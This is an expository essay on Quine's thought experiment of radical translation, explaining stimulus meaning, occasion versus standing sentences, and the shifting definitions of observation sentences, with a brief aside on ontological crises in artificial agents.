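# Observation Sentences and Stimulus Meaning: What Radical Translation Settles and What It Leaves Open

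## How does a translator begin with a completely unknown language?

The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) is known in large part for a problem about translation. A linguist is trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. He has no dictionary or interpreter, and its words resemble none that he knows. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked how much of the language the linguist could translate from the evidence and how much he would have to settle by choice. He answered that the evidence settles part of the language, chiefly sentences about what is happening in plain view, and leaves much of the rest open. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this perhaps the most fascinating and most discussed philosophical argument since Kant. Raatikainen (2005) quotes Putnam's remark in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* and observes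 that readers still disagree about what the thesis says.

Quine came to the problem trained as a logician, not a linguist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, the philosophers who influenced him most were the Logical Empiricists, above all Rudolf Carnap, to whom he dedicated *Word and Object*. They distinguished truths that hold because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried," from truths that report facts people learn from experience. Quine doubted that anyone had a notion of meaning clear enough to support this distinction. He also held that philosophy has no standpoint outside science from which to supply one, so claims about meaning must rest on the sort of evidence a scientist would accept.

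The evidence Quine had in mind is public. "Language is a social art", the preface begins, and he illustrates the point with how people learn single words. Adults can teach a child to say "Red" by approving when the child is looking at something red and disapproving otherwise, because they see the red thing too. "Ouch" is harder to teach because the adult does not feel the child's pain, but the adult can go by a wince or a visible blow. Either way, the teaching depends on things that more than one person can observe. Quine concluded that the only grounds for comparing the meanings of two expressions are people's dispositions to respond outwardly to circumstances that others can check.

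Translation makes that comparison possible because meaning, if there is such a thing, is what a sentence shares with its translation. Raatikainen argues, quoting Quine's later writings, that Quine's target was the philosophers' habit of treating meanings as things that sentences simply have. The result is not advice to field linguists. Quine uses the example of a linguist in the jungle because such a linguist has to build everything up from the evidence and cannot rely on meanings he already knows.

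### Radical translation and its evidence

Most translators have help. A translator between Frisian and English can use the resemblance between related words. Hungarian and English are unrelated, but a translator between them can use equivalences that earlier translators worked out within a shared culture. Quine called translation without any such help radical translation. He imagined a case with no interpreters at all, though he conceded that nobody faces this extreme in practice, since a linguist can nearly always find a chain of people who each know a little of the next language along.

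Some linguists have come close to radical translation, including Kenneth Pike, an American missionary and linguist to whom Quine refers the reader. When Pike went to live among the Mixtec people of southern Mexico in 1935, neither he nor they knew Spanish, so he had to learn their language through that language alone (Headland 2004, *Kenneth Lee Pike*). He later turned the method into a public demonstration. *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* (Thomas 2020) describes one that the University of Michigan filmed in 1977. The organizers had not told Pike which language the speaker would use. He held up leaves, sticks and fruit and wrote down what the speaker said to each, then acted out simple events such as a stick falling. After 20 minutes he had a provisional account of the sounds and basic syntax. The speaker then switched to English, went through Pike's glosses with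 him and told him that the language was Javanese. Quine's linguist has nobody who can tell him in English whether he was right.

The linguist has two kinds of evidence: the forces he can see acting on the native's senses, and the native's observable behavior, "vocal and otherwise". Quine calls the first stimulation, meaning the pattern of light, sound and so on that reaches a person's sensory surfaces. The linguist may not use the native's private thoughts as evidence. Many critics have dismissed the whole argument because this restriction sounds like B. F. Skinner's behaviorist psychology. Raatikainen thinks they dismiss it too quickly, and he seems to be right about what Quine wrote. Quine accepted that people are born with plenty of equipment for learning. He argued only that children learn the language around them by watching and being corrected, "there being no innate language and no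 telepathy", so whatever they end up with must have come through behavior that others could see.

Accounts of the argument also tend to understate the evidence available to the translator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* limits it to the native's assents and dissents. Quine rejected that limit in a later reply to critics, quoted by Raatikainen, in which he counted blushing, stammering, running away, customs and rites as evidence. Assent and dissent are indispensable to the method, but the translator may use anything he can observe.

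Quine's linguist must also limit how long a stimulation can last and still count as present. Suppose a man points to someone who is carrying no gun and says "That man shoots well". At that moment he sees a familiar face, and the shooting that justifies his remark took place long before. The linguist is studying the speaker's present dispositions to respond to present stimulation, and he treats everything earlier as part of how the speaker acquired those dispositions. Quine calls the time limit the modulus and lets the linguist set it as convenient.

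### From listening to asking

A translator begins with sentences that go with conspicuous passing events. A rabbit runs by, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation. This pairs a one-word sentence with another whole sentence, but does not yet establish what the word "gavagai" would stand for inside a longer sentence.

The linguist cannot gather enough evidence just by listening and noting the circumstances. In Quine's example, the native language contains three sentences that in fact correspond to "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit may volunteer any of the three, but he says only one on that occasion, and no two situations are quite alike. The linguist's notes therefore sort the scenes into three groups, one for each sentence, with no scenes in common. He cannot tell from them that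 the native would have accepted "Animal" in every scene where he said "Rabbit", or that he would have accepted it in only some of the scenes where he said "White" (at a white goat, say, but not at a white stone). The linguist needs to know about these overlaps to tell the three sentences apart.

The linguist has to take the initiative and question the native. He says "Gavagai?" in front of a brown rabbit, a white rabbit, a white stone and a goat in turn, and records each time whether the native agrees, disagrees or does neither. Quine admits that a question can suggest its own answer and so slant the data, but he thinks the linguist has no other way to separate terms that apply to some of the same things.

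But asking can miss things too. Thomas retells a story from Daniel Everett, a linguist who studied Pirahã, an Amazonian language. Everett had tried many times to elicit the words for "right hand" and "left hand" without success. Then, on a walk in the jungle, he overheard one speaker tell another to turn upriver, though no river was nearby, and realized that Pirahã speakers give directions by fixed features of the land and not by the sides of the body. His questions had failed because he had assumed a distinction that the language did not draw. Quine's linguist can only query sentences he has already heard or put together, so he must also keep listening.

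### Which word means yes?

All this assumes that the linguist can recognize agreement. He cannot rely on familiar gestures to do so. Quine notes that Turkish gestures are nearly the reverse of American ones, and *Phonetic differences between affirmative and feedback head nods in German Sign Language* mentions the Bulgarian tradition of moving the head sideways to agree. The linguist therefore has to work out the signs of assent and dissent from scratch.

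Suppose the translator asks questions like "Gavagai?" when rabbits or similar things are in view, and keeps getting one of two replies, "Evet" or "Yok" (words Quine borrowed from Turkish). He guesses that they mean yes and no but cannot tell which is which. Quine suggests two experiments. In the first, the translator waits for the native to volunteer a remark and then repeats it back to him. If the native fairly regularly answers "Evet", that favors "Evet" as yes, since people usually agree with what they have just said. In the second, the translator responds to the native's remarks sometimes with "Evet" and sometimes with "Yok". The reply that leaves the native calmer is the better candidate for yes.

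Quine calls both experiments inconclusive. They assume that the native mostly means what he says and would rather have people agree with him than contradict him. The linguist therefore has only a working hypothesis about which responses mean yes and no, and he may guess again if everything he tries afterwards runs into extraordinary difficulty. Every verdict he records from then on, meaning the native's assent to a sentence or dissent from it, depends on this early guess being correct.

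### Prompting

Once the linguist has provisionally identified the native's signs for yes and no, he can test his translation of "Gavagai". Roughly, he looks for evidence that the native would assent to "Gavagai?" under just those stimulations under which the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?", and likewise for dissent. But "under" is too loose, because a stimulation can be present without affecting the answer. Suppose the sentence he is asking about means something like "Someone is away tracking a giraffe". The native knows that a hunter left at dawn, so he assents all day, in front of rabbits, trees or rain. The next day the hunter is back, and the native dissents in front of the same things. If the linguist merely noted what was in view at each answer, he would record a rabbit as a circumstance of assent on one day and of dissent on the next.

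Quine therefore requires that the stimulation prompt, or cause, the verdict. In practice the linguist judges this from the native's behavior, such as scanning the grass or showing recognition. For favorable cases Quine also describes a more formal test. The linguist asks a sentence, gets a verdict, then presents a stimulation and asks again. If the verdict has reversed, he may conclude that the stimulation prompted the second one. For example, "Gavagai?" gets "Yok" when no rabbit is present, and "Evet" after the linguist lets one out of a sack. In the same test, the giraffe sentence gets "Evet" both times.

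The test can miss a relevant stimulus that is already present. If the native has been watching a rabbit all along, adding a second one will not change his answer, but that does not show that rabbits are irrelevant to the sentence. The linguist has to begin from a scene that prompts the opposite answer.

Prompting also differs from eliciting. Dolan (1967) explains that the native hears the linguist's question, so the question and everything else he is sensing together elicit his answer. Only the non-verbal part prompts it. Without this distinction, the linguist could not separate the rabbit's contribution to a "yes" from the question's.

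### Occasion sentences and standing sentences

Quine generalized the difference between the giraffe example and "Gavagai" into a distinction between standing sentences and occasion sentences. A speaker gives a verdict on an occasion sentence only when a present stimulation prompts it anew. Quine's examples are "Gavagai", "Red", "It hurts" and "His face is dirty". Nobody can answer "Red?" today from what he saw yesterday. With a standing sentence, a speaker who is asked again later can repeat his old verdict without a new prompt.

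Events can prompt verdicts on standing sentences too. In the 1880s the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used an interferometer, an instrument that compares beams of light, to look for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists then thought light travelled. Their observations prompted them to dissent from "There is ether drift", and afterwards they could keep dissenting without looking into the instrument again. People can be prompted anew to give a verdict on "The crocuses are out" once a year, and on "The Times has come" once a day.

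Quine intended the examples to form a scale. Standing sentences shade into occasion sentences as the interval between possible promptings shrinks, and a sentence counts as an occasion sentence when that interval is shorter than the modulus. The same sentence can therefore be an occasion sentence when the modulus is *n* seconds and a standing sentence when it is *n* − 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes occasion sentences more simply, as those that are true on some occasions and false on others, but that is a different test. "The Times has come" is true at some hours and false at others, yet Quine counts it as standing because a subscriber who saw the paper at eight can say yes at noon without looking again.

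The difference between standing and occasion sentences decides where the linguist should start. A native asked about a standing sentence will usually give the same answer whatever the linguist shows him, so the linguist learns very little. His answer to an occasion sentence depends on what he is shown. Stimulus meaning, Quine's name for the stimulations that would prompt assent to a sentence together with those that would prompt dissent, is therefore a far better guide to occasion sentences than to standing ones. But answers to some occasion sentences also depend on background knowledge. An informant asked "Bachelor?" at the sight of a face answers from what he happens to know about the man, which the linguist cannot see. At the outset, the linguist can translate only the sentences on which different speakers agree when they witness the same scene.

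### The indeterminacy thesis

The linguist who begins with sentences about rabbits hopes to end with a translation manual, which pairs every sentence of the native language with a sentence of his own. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that linguists could write conflicting manuals for the same language, each of which fits all the speakers' dispositions to verbal behavior. In countless places, these manuals would translate the same native sentence into English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent. Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which manual is correct, not merely that the linguist lacks the means to discover it. His reasons concern how the linguist has to extend his translations beyond the sentences that he can test against passing events.

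Quine qualified his thesis that translation is indeterminate, though summaries often omit the qualification. The firmer a sentence's direct links with non-verbal stimulation, the less its translations can differ from one translation manual to another. "Gavagai", as a sentence, has firm links of this kind. In a 1990 passage that Raatikainen quotes, Quine wrote that it translates as "(Lo, a) rabbit" "firmly enough". He also wrote that translation is "often right, often wrong", and his thesis adds only that two right translations can diverge sharply.

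Others have since applied the same division to artificial agents that replace one model of the world with another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked how such an agent could carry its goal over to the new model, and proposed a map between the two models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible. But two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have radically different internal structures, a difficulty for any such map that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit Quine with popularizing.

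## What exactly is stimulus meaning?

When the linguist first writes "Rabbit" beside "Gavagai", he can compare only the stimulus meanings of the two sentences, that is, the stimulations that would prompt assent to each and those that would prompt dissent. Quine took most care over the idea of a stimulation, on which this definition rests.

### What counts as a stimulation

The linguist has to match stimulations rather than rabbits. If someone sets a lifelike model of a rabbit in the grass, the native assents to "Gavagai?" and the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?", although no rabbit is there. If a real rabbit sits in deep shade or at an awkward angle, both may hesitate. Their verdicts depend on what reaches their eyes, so that is what Quine compares. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that what counts is the shared object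 or event.

For vision, Quine identifies a stimulation with the pattern of colored light that strikes the eye. He stopped at the eye because people's nerve pathways and habits differ, and he wanted only the usage that a society teaches all its members. A linguist can estimate the pattern by noting which way the native is facing and where things stand around him.

The philosopher Erik Stenius objected that such events at the body's surface are not socially observable in any relevant sense. Quine (1968) disagreed in *Replies*, pointing to these allowances for position. He had already granted that the patterns are far finer than any linguist could check. The linguist compares scenes that look much alike and conjectures that the match would hold in every detail.

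Quine's stimulations are patterns that change over time and may last any length up to the modulus, his limit on what counts as present. A frozen pattern would not be enough, because some sentences report movement, and even assent to "Rabbit" depends on what comes just before and after. If a rabbit's image flashes up for an instant in the middle of a rabbitless film, a viewer may not assent, though he would assent to the same image as part of a longer view. Quine imagined an ideal experiment in which a blindfold covers the speaker's eyes before and after each stimulation.

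The pattern also covers the whole field of view. "Fine weather" does not depend on any one object in the scene, and the absence of a rabbit anywhere in view must be able to prompt dissent from "Rabbit". In principle, Quine would include sound, touch and the other senses too.

A sentence's stimulus meaning depends on the choice of modulus. If a man needs twenty seconds to walk round a tree, no stimulation within a five-second modulus will prompt assent to "He has just walked right round it", but some within a thirty-second modulus will. Raising the modulus lets a stimulus meaning include patterns that were previously too long to count.

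Finally, Quine treats a stimulation as a repeatable type, like a tune that can be performed many times. His main reason is that stimulus meaning includes every stimulation that *would* prompt a verdict, and most of these never occur. If stimulations were dated events, the linguist would have to include events that never happen, along with their duplicates, and nobody could say how many duplicates there are. If they are types, each pattern is included once, whether or not it ever occurs. Comparing two speakers also requires that both could receive the same stimulation. That became harder to maintain when Quine later identified stimulations with the firing of a person's own sensory receptors, a change that Kemp (2022) traces in *Observation Sentences Revisited*.

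### The definition

The linguist applies a general test when he lets a rabbit out of a sack and changes the native's answer from "Yok" to "Evet". In this test, σ is the stimulation he is interested in, S is the sentence, and σ′ is some other stimulation.

1. The linguist presents σ′ and asks S. The speaker dissents.
2. The linguist presents σ and asks S again. The speaker assents.

The stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of S if and only if there is some σ′ with which the test would come out this way. The negative stimulus meaning swaps the verdicts, so it contains the stimulations that would turn an assent into a dissent. The stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of the two classes. In symbols close to those of the French philosopher Jules Vuillemin, in *Quine's Concept of Stimulus Meaning*:

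- Σ(+) = {σ : for some σ′, the speaker would dissent from S after σ′ and assent to S after σ}
- Σ(−) = {σ : for some σ′, the speaker would assent to S after σ′ and dissent from S after σ}
- Σ = ⟨Σ(+), Σ(−)⟩

A stimulus meaning therefore belongs to one sentence, for one speaker, at one date, under one modulus. The date matters because a sentence's stimulus meaning can change for a speaker over time. Quine holds that no stimulation can be in both the affirmative and the negative halves of the pair, so if a man says yes to a sentence under one stimulation on Monday and no under the same stimulation on Thursday, Quine concludes that its stimulus meaning has changed for him.

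The affirmative and negative halves of a stimulus meaning do not determine each other, because many stimulations belong to neither. For example, a speaker may get too poor a view to decide. Even if we knew every scene in which the native would say yes, we would not know where he would say no and where he would say nothing, so Quine recommends comparing both halves.

Vuillemin thought the negative half of stimulus meaning was essential to language. He noted that gibbons reportedly have a call for food in front of them but none for food elsewhere. A person who looks at an empty field and dissents from "Rabbit?", by contrast, uses the word when no rabbit is there. The negative half also relates a word to similar words. For example, the negative stimulus meaning of "Red" includes whatever prompts assent to "Blue", along with much else. In a later summary of his lectures, Vuillemin (1976) reported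 the criticism that Quine's definition still could not account for oppositions between words, and proposed pairing a word's stimulus meaning with that of its antonym.

### A worked example

Take a modulus of ten seconds and six stimulations. The linguist records his own verdicts on "Rabbit?" and the native's verdicts on "Gavagai?".

| | What the speaker sees | "Rabbit?" (linguist) | "Gavagai?" (native) |
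|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rabbit hops across open grass | assent | assent |
| 2 | A lifelike model rabbit sits in the grass | assent | assent |
| 3 | Empty grass | dissent | dissent |
| 4 | A goat grazes | dissent | dissent |
| 5 | A brown animal runs through tall grass, only its back visible | no verdict | dissent |
| 6 | A blinding flash dazes him | no verdict | no verdict |

The hopping rabbit goes into the affirmative half just as the rabbit from the sack did. To place the animal in the tall grass, the linguist has to start from a scene that gets a yes. He shows the native the hopping rabbit and then the brown back, and the native switches from "Evet" to "Yok", since he can tell from the way the animal runs that it is no rabbit. The linguist is unsure. Within these six stimulations the pairs are:

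- "Rabbit" for the linguist: ⟨{1, 2}, {3, 4}⟩
- "Gavagai" for the native: ⟨{1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}⟩

The two men differ over the fifth scene, but the affirmative halves are identical. Anyone who compared only those halves would conclude that the sentences match perfectly.

The same six scenes also show why the test needs two steps. Suppose the native works metal and the linguist asks him the native sentence for "Iron is magnetic". He says yes after each of the first five scenes and nothing after the flash. Despite the five assents, no scene has changed his answer, so the pair is ⟨{ }, { }⟩.

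In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) defined stimulus meaning more briefly, and "nearly enough", as the class of situations in which the speaker would assent if asked. This definition includes the first five scenes in the stimulus meaning of the sentence about iron, and it does not capture the disagreement over the brown back. The difference matters little for the examples he had in mind there, such as "It is raining", because people who would say yes to the same scenes will usually also say no to the same ones.

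### Dispositions

Nobody will ever present most of the stimulations in a stimulus meaning, so the definition depends on the word "would". Quine compares the disposition to assent with solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, even if it always stays dry. Similarly, a man with no rabbit in front of him is still disposed to assent to "Rabbit?" if one appears.

Quine distrusted most statements about what would have happened. Adapting an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he compared "If Caesar were in command, he would use the atom bomb" with "If Caesar were in command, he would use catapults". Either sounds right, depending on which facts the speaker keeps fixed. Statements about solubility are more secure because chemists can point to a structure in the sugar that explains why it dissolves. Quine supposed that learning a language leaves some comparable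 condition in a person's nervous system, though he admitted that nobody understood it. In his *Replies*, he described a disposition as "a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism".

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the notion of a verbal disposition was empty. He wrote that the probability of his uttering a given English sentence was empirically no different from the probability of his uttering a given Japanese one. Quine replied that Chomsky had left out the circumstances, and that solubility would also be an empty notion if it meant the probability of dissolving whether or not the thing was in water. Quine meant a speaker's dispositions to respond in one specific circumstance, when someone presents a sentence and waits for his verdict on it.

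That answers the objection as Chomsky stated it, but the linguist still has to learn what the dispositions are. Dolan points out that the linguist must project from a few observed stimulations to two sets that are infinite or at least colossal. Dolan regarded this difficulty as purely technical. A chemist who generalizes about sugar also goes beyond his samples, though he has a theory of sugar to help him.

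### Carnap's questionnaire

Before Quine, Carnap had proposed investigating meaning through cases that never arise. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), he answered Quine's earlier doubts about meaning by describing how a linguist could test claims about it. In his example, linguists study the German of a man called Karl. Two of them might agree about every actual thing to which Karl applies the word "Pferd" and still write different dictionary entries, one "horse" and the other "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no real animal can decide between them. Carnap's linguist therefore describes to Karl a horse with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, or shows him a picture of one, and asks whether he would call it a "Pferd". To allow for vagueness, Carnap gave each word two conditions, one that a thing must meet for Karl to apply the word and one for him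 to refuse it.

Quine's ordered pair has the same form, with classes of stimulations in place of conditions, and he acknowledged the connection. Stimulus meaning can also distinguish "Unicorn" from "Goblin", even though neither unicorns nor goblins exist, because some patterns of light would prompt assent to "Unicorn" but not to "Goblin".

Carnap and Quine differ mainly in who judges the hypothetical case. Carnap's linguist asks Karl what he would say, while Quine's linguist infers from tests what the informant would do if he saw such a thing. Quine's linguist can therefore start before he knows any of the language, but Carnap's needs words for his questions. Carnap also has to decide which descriptions are fair, since a question meant to test "unicorn" cannot contain that word. He had mentioned varying a thing's size, shape and color, and Quine offered stimulations as a firmer way to set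 the same limit.

Carnap's method is closer to Quine's than this suggests. Carnap's linguist begins by pointing at objects and turns to descriptions only after he has interpreted some words. Carnap also imagined a robot that receives a word together with either an object or a description, and affirms, denies or abstains. When an investigator puts an object in front of the robot, the procedure is nearly the same as Quine's.

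Descriptions can cover some cases that stimulations cannot. Carnap's example is iron that is liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, which the laws of physics rule out. A linguist can describe such a thing and ask Karl what he would call it, but Karl could not learn from any pattern of light that the shiny liquid in front of him was iron, or how warm it was.

### One sentence at a time

Quine argued earlier in *Word and Object* that sentences depend on one another. A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red assents to "That's an acid" because he knows a good deal of chemistry, which he could state in other sentences. Quine wondered whether a single sentence has a meaning apart from the theory it belongs to. If it does not, a newcomer has a problem, because he can get into the theory only through its individual sentences.

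Stimulus meaning was Quine's partial solution. It isolates what he called the "net empirical import" of a single sentence. The sight of red litmus paper belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "That's an acid" for a chemist but not for someone who knows no chemistry. The chemist's theory helps determine his verdict, but a linguist who knows nothing of the theory can still record the verdict and move on to the next sentence.

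Quine later used stimulus meaning to explain how linguists can tell phonemes apart. Linguists commonly say that two sounds are distinct phonemes, or separate units in a language's sound system, if swapping one for the other changes the meaning of some expression. This test seems to require a general notion of meaning, which Quine thought nobody had, but he held that stimulus meaning is enough for the purpose. In English, for example, changing the *r* in "That's a rock" to an *l* changes which objects prompt assent.

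### Where the definition gives odd results

Quine listed several cases in which stimulus meaning differs from meaning in the ordinary sense. A stunned speaker, for example, gives no verdicts, so all his sentences have empty stimulus meanings until he recovers. Quine thought this unnatural but harmless, because the linguist can ignore people in that state.

A stimulation that would stun one alert speaker but not another is more awkward. It might belong to the negative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for the hardier speaker and to neither the affirmative nor the negative stimulus meaning for the other, even though both mean the same thing by the sentence and know the same things about rabbits. The anthropologist Raymond Firth suggested another case to Quine. A native may dissent from "Gavagai?" with a rabbit's ears in plain view because he takes it for a hunter's question and the rabbit is in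 no position for a shot.

As worded, the test has another odd result, because it requires only one suitable σ′. Suppose the native first sees fresh rabbit tracks on bare ground and dissents. Then the grass twitches, and he assents because he has seen the tracks. The twitch now belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning, although by itself it would have prompted neither assent nor dissent. Requiring assent after every σ′ that gets a dissent would not help. If the native first saw a man carving a wooden rabbit, he might then doubt a real rabbit in full view, and that view would be excluded from the affirmative stimulus meaning.

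Cases like these weaken the comparison with solubility. Quine observed that the less firmly a disposition rests on known structure, the more any statement about it relies on an unspoken "other things being equal". A speaker's verdicts depend on his alertness, his guess at the questioner's purpose, and his prior knowledge, which Quine calls collateral information.

Quine responded by keeping the definition and relaxing what he expected of the linguist. The linguist translates one sentence by another when their stimulus meanings are close enough, and attributes the remaining differences to interference. In practice, the linguist needs very little evidence. Having heard "Gavagai" once, he tries it in a couple of scenes chosen to rule out "White" and "Animal", then settles on "Rabbit" and stays ready to change his mind.

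Dolan complained that Quine never made clear how similar people's stimulus meanings need to be, given that they must vary with age, health, attention and eyesight. Quine did suggest one refinement, giving a verdict less weight when the speaker hesitates over it. That would reduce the differences caused by vague boundaries, such as the one between red and orange. It would do less to reduce differences caused by what speakers know, because a speaker who knows something the linguist does not may answer without hesitating.

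## Which sentences count as observation sentences, and are they free of theory?

Suppose the native gets a poor glimpse of something moving in the grass. He assents to "Gavagai?" because he saw rabbits near that spot an hour ago. The linguist saw none, so the same glimpse would not prompt him to assent to "Rabbit?". The glimpse therefore belongs to the stimulus meaning of the native's sentence but not to that of the linguist's, though "Rabbit" is plainly a good translation. The difference comes from the native's collateral information.

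The linguist can deal with this case by asking other natives, or the same man on another day. One person's memory of that morning affects only his own verdicts, so the linguist can keep only the stimulations that prompt nearly everybody to assent.

Asking more informants does not help when they all share the same background knowledge. Taking up a suggestion of Davidson's, Quine imagined a local rabbit-fly, which the natives can recognize from some way off by its long wings and erratic movements. Any native who sees one near a half-hidden animal takes the animal for a rabbit and assents. The linguist does not draw this conclusion because he has never heard of the fly.

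Bystanders cause a similar difficulty. If one of them points at the half-hidden animal and says "Gavagai", the informant takes his word for it, while most English speakers learn nothing from the remark. No linguist would test a sentence this way, but stimulus meanings include even patterns that nobody ever presents. The stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" therefore differ on countless patterns that contain spoken hints. The same is true of almost any two sentences from different languages if speakers of one do not understand the other.

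### Meaning and shared knowledge

The natural fix is to count only the stimulations that would prompt assent from someone who understood "Gavagai" and knew nothing else relevant. This would include a clear view of a rabbit and exclude the poor glimpse with the fly. Quine argued that no test could separate these stimulations from the rest.

Quine put the argument abstractly, but the fly can illustrate it. Suppose the natives' ancestors had not noticed the flies and assented only when they had a clear view. Their descendants learn that the flies stay near rabbits, and begin to assent to poor glimpses when a fly is there. One historian says that "Gavagai" kept its meaning and the natives learned a fact about rabbits. Another says that the natives changed the meaning slightly, so that a glimpse with a fly is now enough by itself, as a clear view always was. The two historians agree about every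 verdict any native ever gave. Quine concluded that even a complete record of the past would not decide between them, and that they have no real disagreement.

The linguist could not decide by waiting to see whether the native changes his verdict. If a rat ran out of the grass, the native would switch to "Yok", which suggests that the fly was only a clue. But he would also switch after a clear view if he walked up and found a papier-mâché model. Either sort of stimulation can mislead, so the switch does not show which belongs to the meaning. This argument assumes that only verdicts could settle the question. Someone who thinks a meaning is an idea in the speaker's mind will say that one of the historians is right, even if nobody can find out which.

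This is why Quine let the linguist translate by close rather than identical stimulus meanings. The linguist does not test poor glimpses or scenes with talkative bystanders, and he dismisses the effects of the rabbit-fly if he encounters them only occasionally. Quine admitted that this treats the evidence rather high-handedly. The linguist can do so because he expects any people who live among rabbits to have a short expression for them, and Quine wrote that in practice this expectation "counts overwhelmingly". Even the translation of "Gavagai" depends partly on an assumption the linguist brought with him.

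### From "Red" to "Bachelor"

Collateral information affects some sentences far more than others. A person can usually tell whether a thing is red by looking, though he may change his mind if he learns that the lighting is odd. He needs a little more knowledge to tell whether it is a rabbit, and to tell whether someone is a bachelor he relies almost entirely on memory.

Quine defined observation sentences by how far speakers agree about them. He could not define them as sentences that people judge by meaning alone, because he had argued that nobody can separate meaning from shared information. On his definition, an occasion sentence is more observational the more closely its stimulus meanings match across speakers. Two natives will give the same verdicts on "Red" in almost every scene and on "Rabbit" in most, but they will agree about "Bachelor" only to the extent that they know the same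 people. Quine used "observation sentence" loosely for any sentence high on this scale. Only "Red" qualifies in a narrow sense, but "Rabbit" also qualifies in a wider one.

A sentence's observationality, unlike its stimulus meaning, depends on a whole community. Knowledge that everyone in the community shares does not lower it. If every native uses the rabbit-fly as a clue to rabbits, their verdicts still agree, and "Gavagai" is as observational as if the fly did not exist. Quine accepted this result because he doubted that anyone could say what removing the shared knowledge would amount to.

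Quine explained the scale by how people learn the sentences. Adults teach a child "Red" and "Rabbit" mostly by direct pointing, so speakers end up with much the same responses to what they see. A child learns "Bachelor" through other sentences, about marriage for example, which are fairly standard across the community. But which faces prompt a speaker's assent depends on whom he has met and what he has heard about them. The linguist notices the difference as soon as he starts to collect examples. The scenes in which natives assent to "Gavagai" share a feature that is as conspicuous to him as to them, so he can correctly predict the next case. The faces that prompt one man's assent to "Bachelor" have no common look, and any pattern the linguist thinks he has found will soon break down.

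A longer modulus raises observationality. Suppose one native saw rabbits by the tree five minutes ago and another did not. Under a modulus of ten seconds, the same movement in the grass prompts only the first man to assent, so their stimulus meanings differ. Under a modulus of ten minutes, the first man's stimulation includes the earlier sight of the rabbits. The second man would also have assented after those ten minutes, so their stimulus meanings agree even though they have seen different things. With a modulus long enough to cover the time people take to get to know their friends, even "Bachelor" becomes more observational. A linguist could do little with such a modulus, though, because he would have to know years of each informant's life to record a single stimulation.

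Agreement between speakers' stimulus meanings is a poor measure for most standing sentences. The stimulus meaning of "Iron is magnetic" is nearly empty for everyone, so speakers agree only because there is almost nothing to differ over. Quine extended the measure to standing sentences whose verdicts change often. He thought a linguist could translate "The tide is out" by roughly matching stimulus meanings, but not "There is a famous novelist on board".

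### Quine's later definitions

Philosophers of science also wanted a class of observation sentences, because scientists test their theories against reports of what they observe. Around 1932, members of the Vienna Circle, the group of Logical Empiricists that included Carnap, disagreed about what these reports should be like. Some wanted descriptions of sense impressions. Others wanted statements about the outside world, such as "A red cube is standing on the table". Otto Neurath wanted the observer included, as in "Otto now sees a red cube on the table". Quine thought the Circle had no objective way to settle the question, and he proposed one in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969).

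Quine began with the idea that a verdict on an observation sentence depends only on the stimulation present at the time. But a person with no stored information would not know the language, so he also allowed stored information, but only what is needed to understand the sentence. This requires a line between understanding a sentence and knowing other things, which he thought nobody could draw. He therefore replaced the information needed for understanding with what the whole community accepts. He did not claim that the two are the same. All English speakers accept that there have been black dogs, but nobody thinks this is true by the meaning of the words. He thought only that community agreement was enough to define observation. He then defined an observation sentence as one that gets the same verdict from every speaker of the language who receives the same present stimulation, whatever their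 past experience.

Taken strictly, this definition excludes "Rabbit". Two people who get the same poor glimpse may give different answers because only one of them had seen rabbits nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem remains even with a clear view. If someone has set up a convincing fake, a viewer who knows about it will dissent from "Rabbit?" and one who doesn't will assent, though the same light reaches both. Odd lighting causes the same problem for "Red". Perhaps no sentence about the outside world passes a strict test, and the encyclopedia concludes that observationality must be a matter of degree.

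Harold Morick (1975), in *Observation and Subjectivity in Quine*, argued that the 1969 definition also admits too much. Quine had wanted it to free the notion of observation from anything subjective, but anyone standing in front of a lake would assent to "I think I see water", which is a report on the speaker's own state of mind. Quine could not exclude such reports by banning personal pronouns, because "It hurts" would still qualify, and banning "it" as well would exclude "It is raining". Morick also raised a smaller point, which he credited to Edwin Martin. Quine had said that his test picks out exactly the sentences that people can learn by pointing. But speakers agree about "Not red" as much as they agree about "Red", and Quine himself was inclined to think that nobody could learn "Not red" by pointing.

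Quine reworded his definition in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990, revised 1992). By then he had given up comparing one person's stimulations with another's, because no two people have the same sensory receptors. Under the new definition, which Kemp quotes, an observation sentence is an occasion sentence about which speakers can "agree outright on witnessing the occasion". This excludes "It hurts", because when a carpenter hits his thumb, everyone in the workshop witnesses the occasion but only he assents. It does less to exclude "I think I see water", since two people beside the same lake will both assent.

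In that book Quine also treated observationality as all or nothing. According to Kemp, Quine's later papers went back to degrees in 1993 and returned to all or nothing in 1996, this time with a separate scale for how much theory a sentence involves. *Oraciones observacionales y empirismo ilustrado en la filosofía de Quine* (Ávila 2014) illustrates the final position with "This is blue" and "This is a rabbit". Both are equally observation sentences, but "rabbit" involves more theory than "blue" because a speaker has to have mastered talk of bodies to use it.

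The separate scale was an improvement, because how far people agree on the spot and how much theory their words involve are different matters. But it does not help with the convincing fake. People who know about the fake and people who do not will disagree on the spot about "Rabbit", so there seems to be reason to keep degrees of observationality as well.

### Do scientists with different theories observe the same thing?

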